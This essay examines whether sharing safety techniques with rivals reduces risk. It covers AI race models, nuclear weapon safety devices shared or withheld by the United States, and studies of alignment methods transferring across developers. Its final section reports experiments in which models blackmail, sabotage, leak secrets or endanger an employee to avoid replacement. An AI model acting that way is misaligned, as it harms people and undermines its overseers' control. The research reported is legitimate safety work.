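*Notes on risk compensation* uses a model of a single AI developer to explain when the effect is large. The developer gets *b* + *C* if its system avoids catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, where *b* is the value of life without AI and *C* is the capability of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety work that outsiders have done. As capability increases, the value of survival rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *b*), while the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer chooses *C* = *S* − *b*, where these rates are equal, or builds nothing if *S* is smaller than *b*.

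When *b* is 1, each doubling of safety work, *S*, from 1 to 4 makes a catastrophe more likely. With *S* at 1, the developer builds nothing and there is no risk. With *S* at 2, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. With *S* at 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance rises to 53 percent.

This result assumes that more capability is always useful. If capability above 3 were useless, raising *S* to 12 would cut the risk to 22 percent, and further safety work would keep lowering it. Aviation probably went through both phases. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flights and more crashes. Airlines today have little to gain from reckless flying, so passengers keep most of the benefit of further improvements. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, driving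 slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning, and there is especially strong evidence that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risk. The essay takes no position on how large this effect is for AI, but a close AI race seems more like NASCAR than an airline.

The model also leaves out a simpler way for a rival to waste outside help, which is to cut its own safety research by a similar amount.

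### What a race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability lies between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* is the enmity between teams. At *h* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

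Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and a win is worth *sh* more to it than a rival's win. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, its risk also rises by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *sh*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*hn*), or 1 if that is lower. Greater enmity (*h*) and more teams (*n*) both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because lowering safety seldom changes the winner when teams differ widely in capability.

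Armstrong and colleagues did not include shared safety techniques in their model, but one is easy to add. A team loses one point of score for each point of safety. If every team had a technique that cut this loss to half a point, the effect on everyone's choices would be the same as doubling *μ*. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when *μ* starts at 1.5.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
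|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *h* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *h* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *h* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *h* = 1, safety at half price | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, *h* = 1, safety at half price | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Making safety work faster lowers the risk in every column of the table. This is the best reply to the seatbelt argument, that better protection encourages people to take more risk. Racers skip safety work because it slows them down, a delay that *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls the "safety tax". A method that reduces the delay also reduces the lead that a racer can gain by skipping the work.

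This result depends on three assumptions: every team receives the technique, the prize for winning is fixed (so a safer winner has no reason to build something more powerful), and the technique does not change the teams' capabilities. When every team knows all capabilities and *h* is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team, up to the maximum of 1. If sharing also helped the second team catch up, so that the lead shrank from 0.6 to 0.4, the leader's chance of causing a disaster would rise from 40 to 60 percent.

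### When a safer technology makes the race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that choose how powerful a technology to deploy. Over time, the states move through three levels of knowledge about the technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the highest level, deployment is safe and certain to work. At the lower levels, a more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Losing is bad for a state, but always less bad than a disaster.

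In this model, a safety improvement makes each deployment of the most powerful version less dangerous, but it may also lead states that had been holding that version back to use it. In Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity example, one state starts ahead, and a cautious deployment has a 5 percent chance of disaster. When the most powerful version has a risk above about 20 percent, both states can settle on waiting, and on deploying only the cautious version if the laggard catches up. The chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 22 percent to 16 percent, both states deploy it at once, and that chance rises to about 17 percent.

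Further safety improvements reduce the danger, since both states are already as reckless as they can be. But even at a 5 percent risk per deployment, the lowest the example allows, the race remains slightly more dangerous than when both states were too frightened to use the technology. Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a real case. Major militaries have kept humans in the loop for fear of horrific mistakes, and partial progress on safety might persuade them to stop doing so. Critics have made a similar argument against locks on nuclear weapons.

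Sharing helps in the extended version of *Racing to the Precipice* because the technique reduces what a racer gains by being reckless. It hurts in *Safety Not Guaranteed* because the technique reduces the harm from recklessness but leaves the powerful version just as useful for winning. Real techniques could do either. An automated test that takes two days instead of two months mostly reduces the gain from skipping tests. A monitor that makes an unmanageable model manageable gives the model's owner a reason to deploy it, so the monitor is riskier to share, even if engineers would rate it the bigger advance in safety.

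In the model, greater enmity between rivals never lowers the risk and often raises it, but it also makes sharing safety techniques more likely to help. Bitter rivals already deploy the most dangerous version they have, so they have little room to become more reckless when that version is made safer. Moderate rivals have been holding back, so they have more room to increase the risks they take. On this reasoning, an American safety technique could do more good in a hostile China racing at full speed than in a cautious one, though diplomats would find the cautious China much easier to deal with.

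Better safety methods may rarely increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues. In that model, a safety breakthrough that everyone adopts can leave AI systems as risky as before, because companies trade the added safety for performance. Total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the rule that decides the winner takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation calls this plausible in the model but highly unlikely in practice. The benefit of a safety technique is more likely to last when developers are near a "performance boundary", beyond which extra performance costs too much to pursue. However, the boundary may move if the technique also helps researchers develop more capable systems.

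### Learning about the rival

States that exchange methods also learn something about each other's progress, which usually makes the race more dangerous in the table above. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify this result by adding luck. The state with the higher score is then more likely, but not certain, to win, and a parameter *m*, the "decisiveness" of the race, sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73 percent chance when *m* is 10.

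When a race is not very decisive, a state that can see its rival's capability usually takes less risk than one that has to guess, because a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. When the race is highly decisive and enmity is high, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy, because two states that discover they are close will cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with enmity at 0.9, in which the switch comes when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures, which would make frank technical exchanges safer early in a race than near its end.

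The historical cases are only suggestive. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States built missiles rapidly because its planners believed they were behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But when the launch of Sputnik accurately showed Washington that the race was close, Washington sped up.

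In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Both states then spend less on safety, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own caution, while part of the benefit depends on what the other does. This version probably fits AI better, since a developer can cause an accident without winning the race.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Racers will offset a safety improvement by taking more risk only if they respond to the level of risk, and in some recent models they respond weakly or not at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player, whoever causes it. Each player faces the same loss whether it deploys first or second, so the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing. This suggests that a technique that made the catastrophe smaller would not encourage racing either,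 and that its benefit would remain. The argument depends on the loss being the same in both cases, which a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival would not expect.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but whether it makes that AI more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms. The effect on danger reverses at a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A safety technique that frees engineers for other work is similar to giving firms more resources, so its effect might also depend on the number of competitors.

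### People in race games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people respond to the level of risk. The study recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every choice had been unsafe.

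Players whose maximum chance of losing everything was 60 percent chose unsafe development about as often as players whose maximum was 90 percent. The 10 percent group, added later, differed more, but the difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. If people behave the same at 60 and 90 percent, a technique that lowers the maximum from 90 to 60 would not lead them to choose unsafe development more often. For a winner who chose unsafe development half the time, the chance of losing everything would fall from 45 to 30 percent.

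The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who fell behind also seemed more likely to play unsafe, though that result was statistically weaker. These patterns come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and they do not prove cause and effect.

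The experiment is only mildly encouraging for advocates of sharing. Ordinary people played a short game for small stakes, and an accident hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A government with a staff of analysts may consider the difference between 60 and 90 percent much more carefully than the players did. The importance of the rival's last move also suggests that a state gains more from a technique if its rival can see that the state is being careful.

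Role-playing exercises provide less rigorous evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players found cooperation hard, that in most games states raced each other through their companies, and that racing led the companies to ignore or minimise safety. It also notes that poor safety at one country's leading firm can lead an opposing state to launch a physical attack. This supports the link between a rival's carelessness and preventive action, although players do not face the real consequences of starting a war.

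### A rival that is behind

A laggard may have the most to gain from a shared technique, because it has less time for safety research than the leader and understands its own systems less well. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is close enough to have a chance of winning, and hostile enough to want badly to win, will deploy whatever it has. In one example, this carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. Once the laggard has caught up with the leader's knowledge, it can reach the same performance with a 1 percent chance of disaster, and it often prefers to do so. For a rival like this, help with safety could lower the total risk even if some capability also leaked.

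The same help can backfire with a weaker or less hostile laggard, because catching up gives it a reason to compete when it would otherwise have waited. A government would have to judge which sort of rival it faces, and Chinese developers might be one sort in general-purpose models and the other in some military application. Stafford and colleagues ask researchers to consider that sharing small advances in safety research on weapons could sometimes backfire. They suggest that it would sometimes be better to wait until the work has gone far enough to reduce the risk substantially. In other cases, researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it over the dangerous one.

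A government could also ask for something in return for sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side loses by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither very small nor very large.

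## What happened when the United States considered sharing nuclear weapon safety devices

The race models assume that a state can hand a safety technique to its rival and that the rival can use it. American officials have had to decide several times whether to share safety devices for nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four of these decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), using archives and interviews. The United States shared a basic device with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963 and more complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007. It withheld complex devices from China (1990–1999) and Pakistan (1998–2003). Ding attributes much of the difference to how complex the devices were. A government can share a simple device by explaining the idea, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from both sides to meet regularly and trust each other.

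### What the devices do

A PAL's coded lock holds the arming circuit open, which stops a thief or a rebellious officer from setting off the weapon. An *environmental sensing device* guards mainly against accidents. It blocks arming until the weapon has experienced the physical conditions of real use, such as the sustained acceleration of a missile launch or the long fall of a bomb. A warhead that falls off a lorry or sits in a burning aircraft does not meet those conditions.

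The first permissive action links (PALs) were electromechanical combination locks with short codes. Engineers later built the locks deep into the warhead and limited the number of wrong attempts. Designers of such a lock have to know how current reaches the detonators and what fire or drilling would do to each part along the way. An environmental sensor also has to suit the particular missile or bomb. Advice on either device could therefore reveal the adviser's warhead designs, the recipient's, or both.

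Some protections are part of the warhead's design rather than separate devices. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation of its high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Insensitive high explosives, which fire or impact is unlikely to set off, give further protection. A state whose warheads lack these features may have to redesign the warheads to add them.

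### An idea the Soviet Union could use

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, where allied troops had some of the weapons close at hand. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would install similar locks on its own weapons.

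American officials conveyed the principle that a nuclear weapon should have a coded lock and that the political leadership should hold the code. Once they had explained the idea, they had no programme to continue or cancel. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks, but its leadership already had strong reasons to control its officers tightly, so it is hard to tell how much the American hint contributed.

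### Russian and American engineers

Complex weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), Jerry Freedman, a former US defence official, recalls that in 1995 he asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy atomic energy minister, what worried him most about maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. Ryabev answered "People", explaining that small changes build up in a weapon over the years and that people who have never designed or tested one may not recognise which changes are dangerous.

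By then the two countries' weapon scientists knew each other well and had measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites in 1988. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had to bring home and dismantle weapons in unprecedented numbers, some of them past their certified lifetime. In December 1992, Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF, the Russian counterpart of the Los Alamos laboratory, proposed direct, unclassified talks on warhead safety, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

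The American government was slow to answer, so the weapons laboratories started without a formal agreement. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, set aside $1 million, and the State Department approved joint seminars. By the end of September 1993, about 40 small projects worth a total of $500,000 were under way. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX) in December 1994. In March 1996, a directive from President Clinton made it American policy to help sustain the competence of Russia's weapon scientists.

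The laboratories completed more than 100 joint projects under the agreement. Each side built an electronic system for monitoring stored warheads, and the two laboratories then swapped systems and tested them. Russia's weapon specialists and defence ministry later tested their own version at a military site near Saint Petersburg. At a workshop in 2000, American specialists explained how they used an industrial solvent to remove high explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts. A Russian participant called the explanation a gift. According to CISAC, one Russian safety expert credited the exchanges with new federal regulations on weapon safety and emergency response.

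Most of the work participants describe in the roundtable concerns storing, moving, monitoring and dismantling warheads. They do not mention PALs, and one of the three working groups dealt specifically with protection through "external means". The exchange is good evidence that former enemies can work together on complex safety problems that come close to their secrets, but weaker evidence that one state will help another build a lock into its warheads.

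The participants disagree about why the exchange ended. After the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, the programme gained more money, laboratories and topics. Several American participants say its focus drifted from safety towards arms control. Work on "transparency", which meant ways to confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead, came ever closer to secret information. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapon scientist, recalls that politicians told his institute in 2003 to sign no new contracts. The agreement lapsed in 2005. The next year the United States proposed extra documents on liability and intellectual property, and during the long discussions that followed there was no legal basis for new work. The laboratories ended the last projects by 2009.

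CISAC blames both governments, citing Washington's legal restrictions and change of priorities, and Moscow's growing resistance to American technical staff at its sites. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* quotes two American veterans of the exchange who regret that younger specialists are not forming such relationships.

### China asks for help

China had asked for American help with PALs well before the period that Ding examined, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen, and the Chinese scientists there asked him for help with the locks. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear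 Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping states without nuclear weapons acquire them, but it counts any country that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had done so in 1964. The locks were also not weapons themselves. Officials may have been interpreting the law cautiously, or they may have had other reasons for refusing.

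The laboratories stayed in contact with Chinese weapon scientists, and in 1994 Hecker and colleagues wrote an assessment of the Chinese arsenal for the Energy Department. They concluded that its designers had put reliability first and depended on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently were not one-point safe and did not yet contain insensitive high explosives. When Hecker visited that October, his hosts showed particular interest in working together on the built-in safety and security of weapons. Hecker recommended this to the Energy Department as one of four areas for cooperation.

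The State Department decided to start with only nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six departments and agencies supervised the laboratories' contacts, and most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The narrower programme brought in civilian laboratories on both sides, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapon designers. The programme's high point came in June 1998, when a civilian institute in Beijing hosted a week-long demonstration of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The American scientists hoped that such work would build enough trust for the two sides to resume discussing weapon safety.

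The discussions never got as far as sharing the devices. In January 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in a classified report that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. In March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors later charged Lee with mishandling restricted information but never with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count. Stanford scholars who examined the Cox report found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions.

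The accusations had some basis. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, because such contacts might help with safety and control of the arsenal. According to Hecker, Washington ignored that advice. American agencies discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut its weapon scientists off from the Energy Department's laboratories altogether.

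A few years later both sides wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the nuclear arsenal, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "mutually beneficial", because many in the Bush administration still believed what the Cox report had implied. The wording mattered personally to Chinese weapon scientists, because the report had led many people in China to believe that the scientists owed their achievements to theft. The Obama administration would not write the letter either. American laboratories helped China's civilian nuclear sector during the 2000s, but the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme.

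China improved its warheads without American help. In July 1996 it conducted a test that it said demonstrated a device with insensitive high explosives. The 1994 assessment suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, and Hecker finds evidence of close ties between Chinese and Russian weapons institutes from 1992 to today. As far as open sources show, though, those ties concern the science behind weapons much more than safety. The American refusal may have delayed some safety improvements, and it certainly deprived the United States of a rare view of the Chinese weapons complex.

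### Contact without hardware

Stanford researchers later resumed contact with some of the same people through six workshops in Beijing from 2014 to 2019. A research centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, strongly supported the workshops. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) explains that the organisers avoided hardware design because China could by then build whatever security equipment it wanted, and because American officials were increasingly concerned about accidental transfers of technology. The two sides instead discussed which threats mattered and what a defence against them would have to do.

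In one workshop, participants invented ways terrorists might obtain radioactive material and spread it over a fictional city. In another, they compared sets of radiation detectors that might stop such attacks. The last two workshops dealt with North Korea. The COVID-19 pandemic halted the programme in early 2020.

The approach worked politically, but its topics were only distantly related to China's own warheads. Brandt and Hecker judge it a success mainly by attendance, broad participation and encouragement from Chinese colleagues, and acknowledge that such programmes are hard to measure. Contact can still change minds about a danger. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, Chinese colleagues replied that it was not a problem in China, but they took it seriously after several visits and workshops.

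Hecker believes that American cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institutes passed on what they learned. But he writes that the Americans lost direct contact with the military sites, so they are not sure how much those sites adopted. Official cooperation has since stalled again. In July 2026, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, held a meeting of Chinese and American experts near Beijing to continue the discussions.

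### Pakistan and the fear of backdoors

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The programme paid for training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to detect nuclear material. The administration also considered sharing PALs but decided that the law did not allow it. The legal objection was stronger than in China's case because Pakistan is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

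The Pakistanis suspected that American technology inside their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. This was a sensible worry, because a lock has to be able to stop a weapon from working, and only an expert with full access could rule out a second way to trigger the lock. Pakistan could not easily give American engineers enough access to fit a complex lock without also giving them a chance to tamper.

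Soviet scientists faced a smaller version of this problem in 1988, when they feared that American cables at their test site might pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed secrets about the explosion. The two sides agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the Americans did not need for their measurement. The exchange of monitoring systems under WSSX suggests another answer. Each side built its own equipment and lent a copy to the other for testing, so neither had to put a foreign device into service. A recipient that builds its own version has less to fear from backdoors, but it needs more knowledge from the giver.

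### Testing Ding's explanation

The table adds the Chinese request of 1982 to Ding's four cases.

| Case | Device | Regular contact between weapon engineers | Political relations | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | No | Hostile | Yes |
| China, 1982 | Unclear | Just beginning | Fairly good | No |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Some, then mostly through civilian institutes | Mixed | No |
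| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Poor, then allied | No |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Yes | Good, then worsening | Yes, mostly outside the warhead |

Concern about the spread of nuclear weapons fits the American decisions better than hostility between governments does. American officials explained PALs to the Soviet Union soon after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, yet refused China while the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union. Concern about the spread of weapons is consistent with the refusal to Pakistan, and it contributed to American caution about China, which officials suspected of helping other countries' weapons programmes.

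Domestic politics clearly mattered in 1999, when the espionage charges ended contacts that might have led to work on weapon safety. But the charges came too late to explain the refusal in 1982 or the State Department's decision in 1994 to leave weapon safety out, although worry about spying was already strong by 1994.

Russia also needed money. Sandia spent in Russia at least 80 percent of the government funding it received for the collaboration. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a Russian institute that designs warhead components, admits in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable that curiosity and "materialistic interest" first attracted his colleagues. Voznyuk denies that economics was the main reason. Still, the roundtable leaves the impression that the exchange owed a good deal to Russia's weakness in the 1990s. A confident, well-funded rival might have been less willing to cooperate.

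Ding's explanation fits all four of the original cases, and Hecker's account of the 1990s supports part of it. When American contacts shifted from China's weapon designers to its civilian institutes, the two sides lost the chance to discuss warhead safety. But contact also depends on politics. Chinese and American weapon scientists were eager to talk in 1994, but their governments decided how far they could go. Trust between engineers seems necessary for sharing a complex device, but it is not enough.

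Whether the American refusal of China's 1982 request fits Ding's theory depends on what kind of lock China wanted. PALs had been public knowledge for 20 years, so China presumably wanted more than the basic idea. If it wanted help with a modern lock, the refusal fits the theory, because the two countries' weapon engineers barely knew each other. If a simple lock would have been enough, the theory predicts that the United States would have helped, so the refusal counts against it. Only one of the original four cases involved a simple device, which is too few to show how reliably states share such devices.

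### Locks and readiness

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, has objected that even a lock that works perfectly may encourage a state to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Some states store warheads separately from missiles. This slows a launch but protects against unauthorised use, because a rogue officer would have to obtain both and put them together. A government that trusts its locks may feel able to assemble its weapons and spread them among more units, where they are more exposed to accidents and theft. The government could also launch them in a panic, and a PAL would not prevent this because the order to fire comes with the code.

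This would be a nuclear case of offsetting behaviour, though the evidence is uncertain. Hecker describes China moving towards a larger and readier nuclear force, which it has done without American locks. That suggests readiness depends heavily on other things, such as whether a government fears losing its weapons in a first strike. But China may well have its own locks, and these could have made its leaders more comfortable with the change.

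### What carries over to AI

The closest AI counterpart to a PAL is probably a control that stops unauthorised people from running a model or changing its settings. Alignment techniques are more like one-point safety because they shape the system itself. To apply them well, engineers may need to know a great deal about how a model was trained. On Ding's account, technology that depends on such detailed knowledge passes between people who work together.

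Part of this is different for software, which developers can copy at almost no cost. Researchers have already published many alignment methods, and a Chinese engineer can study and modify a published method without asking an American for it. That engineer also has less reason to fear a hidden kill switch than a Pakistani officer would with a sealed American component. Experience in making a method work on a particular model is still scarce, and it would take experiments on AI systems to find out how much of that experience is needed.

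Nuclear engineers could also test much of what they shared. American and Russian designers ran impact and fire tests on a container for warhead material before they settled on its design. American specialists had used their solvent on real warhead parts before they described it to the Russians. But nobody yet knows whether today's alignment techniques will work on much more capable AI systems. A government that shares them could therefore give its rival false confidence, and could be overconfident itself.

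Trust also took a long time to build. Ilkaev raised the safety of dismantling warheads in December 1992, and the two sides held their first formal workshop on it in June 2000. Old warheads changed slowly enough that the advice was still useful. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so if an exchange took seven years to reach its main subject, the advice would come many model generations too late.

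The nuclear cases provide little evidence about preventive action. American officials wanted to prevent theft, accidents and unauthorised launches, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were considering attacking the recipient because its weapons were unsafe. After its split with the Soviet Union, China hid some weapons laboratories in the hills because it worried that the Soviets might bomb them. Better locks on Chinese warheads would not have reassured a Soviet leadership that feared China having the bomb at all.

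## Whether a safety method works outside the laboratory that made it

Sharing a safety method does little good if the method never worked well or works only on its developer's models. Even a method that would work on a rival's models may fail if the rival's engineers cannot reproduce it from a written account. Tacit knowledge accounted for much of that difficulty in the nuclear cases. AI researchers can test for each of these problems directly, and in 2026 teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested alignment techniques that other researchers had published.

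### Why a method might not transfer

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge quantity of text, which produces a *base model*. They then fine-tune it on example conversations and use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and completed tasks. Most alignment techniques come late in this process and adjust what the earlier stages produced, so the same technique can affect two models differently.

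*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same fine-tuning data can teach models different values, depending on their earlier training. The researchers trained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B base model on different documents. One set explained a taste for certain cheeses as a preference for affordable things, and the other as a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy favoured cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. A developer that shared only the conversations would not know which values another model would learn from them.

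Pretraining matters in less artificial cases too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied "agentic misalignment" in Anthropic's models by putting them in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal or avoid replacement by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They concluded that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about rogue AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A rival's base model was pretrained on different text and may fall back on different behavior.

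The rival's model may also have had different safety training, or none. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares four families of open models. Meta filtered unsafe content out of Llama's pretraining data, then tuned the model for safety in two stages. Alibaba tuned Qwen on a dataset chosen partly for safety, using a different training algorithm. Google considered safety when it selected Gemma's fine-tuning data but described no specific safety tuning, and Mistral apparently released its model without any. A technique that refines existing safety training would have much less to refine in Mistral's model.

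Reinforcement learning adds another difference. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that used tools. Kutasov and colleagues got better results when they added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. A rival could copy the safety training exactly and still undermine it with badly designed coding tasks.

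Trained behaviour can also vary with language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points more often in Chinese (about 26 percent) than in English (7 percent). This was a test of censorship, but it suggests that safety training in English may not work equally well in Chinese.

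Finally, developers deploy their models differently. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter out dangerous requests. But many leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. A safeguard designed for a model on company servers may therefore be useless for these models.

### An alignment technique on Chinese models

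The best evidence that an alignment technique can work on another developer's models also comes from Li and colleagues, who did their research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They applied their technique to two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first trained each model on documents discussing a "model spec", which describes how the model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned it on short conversations in which an assistant followed the spec.

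In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The table shows how often it did something harmful.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

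The method in the middle row, based on the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, cut harmful behaviour by about three quarters on the newer Qwen model but by less than a third on the older one. So a technique's effect can vary a great deal even between two generations of one company's models. The full technique worked well on both, although fine-tuning with written-out reasoning matched it on Qwen3 when Li and colleagues used far more examples.

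These are large effects, and Alibaba, not Anthropic, had originally trained the two models. But the models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Li and colleagues also did the further training themselves, so their result is little evidence of whether Alibaba's own engineers could have done the same from a written description, though the published code would help them.

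### Attempts by other laboratories

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a less successful attempt. Tice and colleagues had found that training a model on stories and articles about well-behaved AI made it behave better, while material about badly behaved AI made it behave worse. OpenAI's researchers tried the published dataset on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, a second on as many about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

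On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had reported. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AI did about as well on most tests as the one that had read about bad AI. It blackmailed less but did worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

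OpenAI's engineers had no trouble using the dataset, so the likelier problem is that the technique's effect was narrow to begin with. Tice and colleagues had not tested it on realistic agent tasks or after the kind of reasoning training that leading models receive. OpenAI calls its own results preliminary and notes that other kinds of documents might work better. It also left out the usual safety training to isolate the documents' effect, which might be larger or smaller in a finished product.

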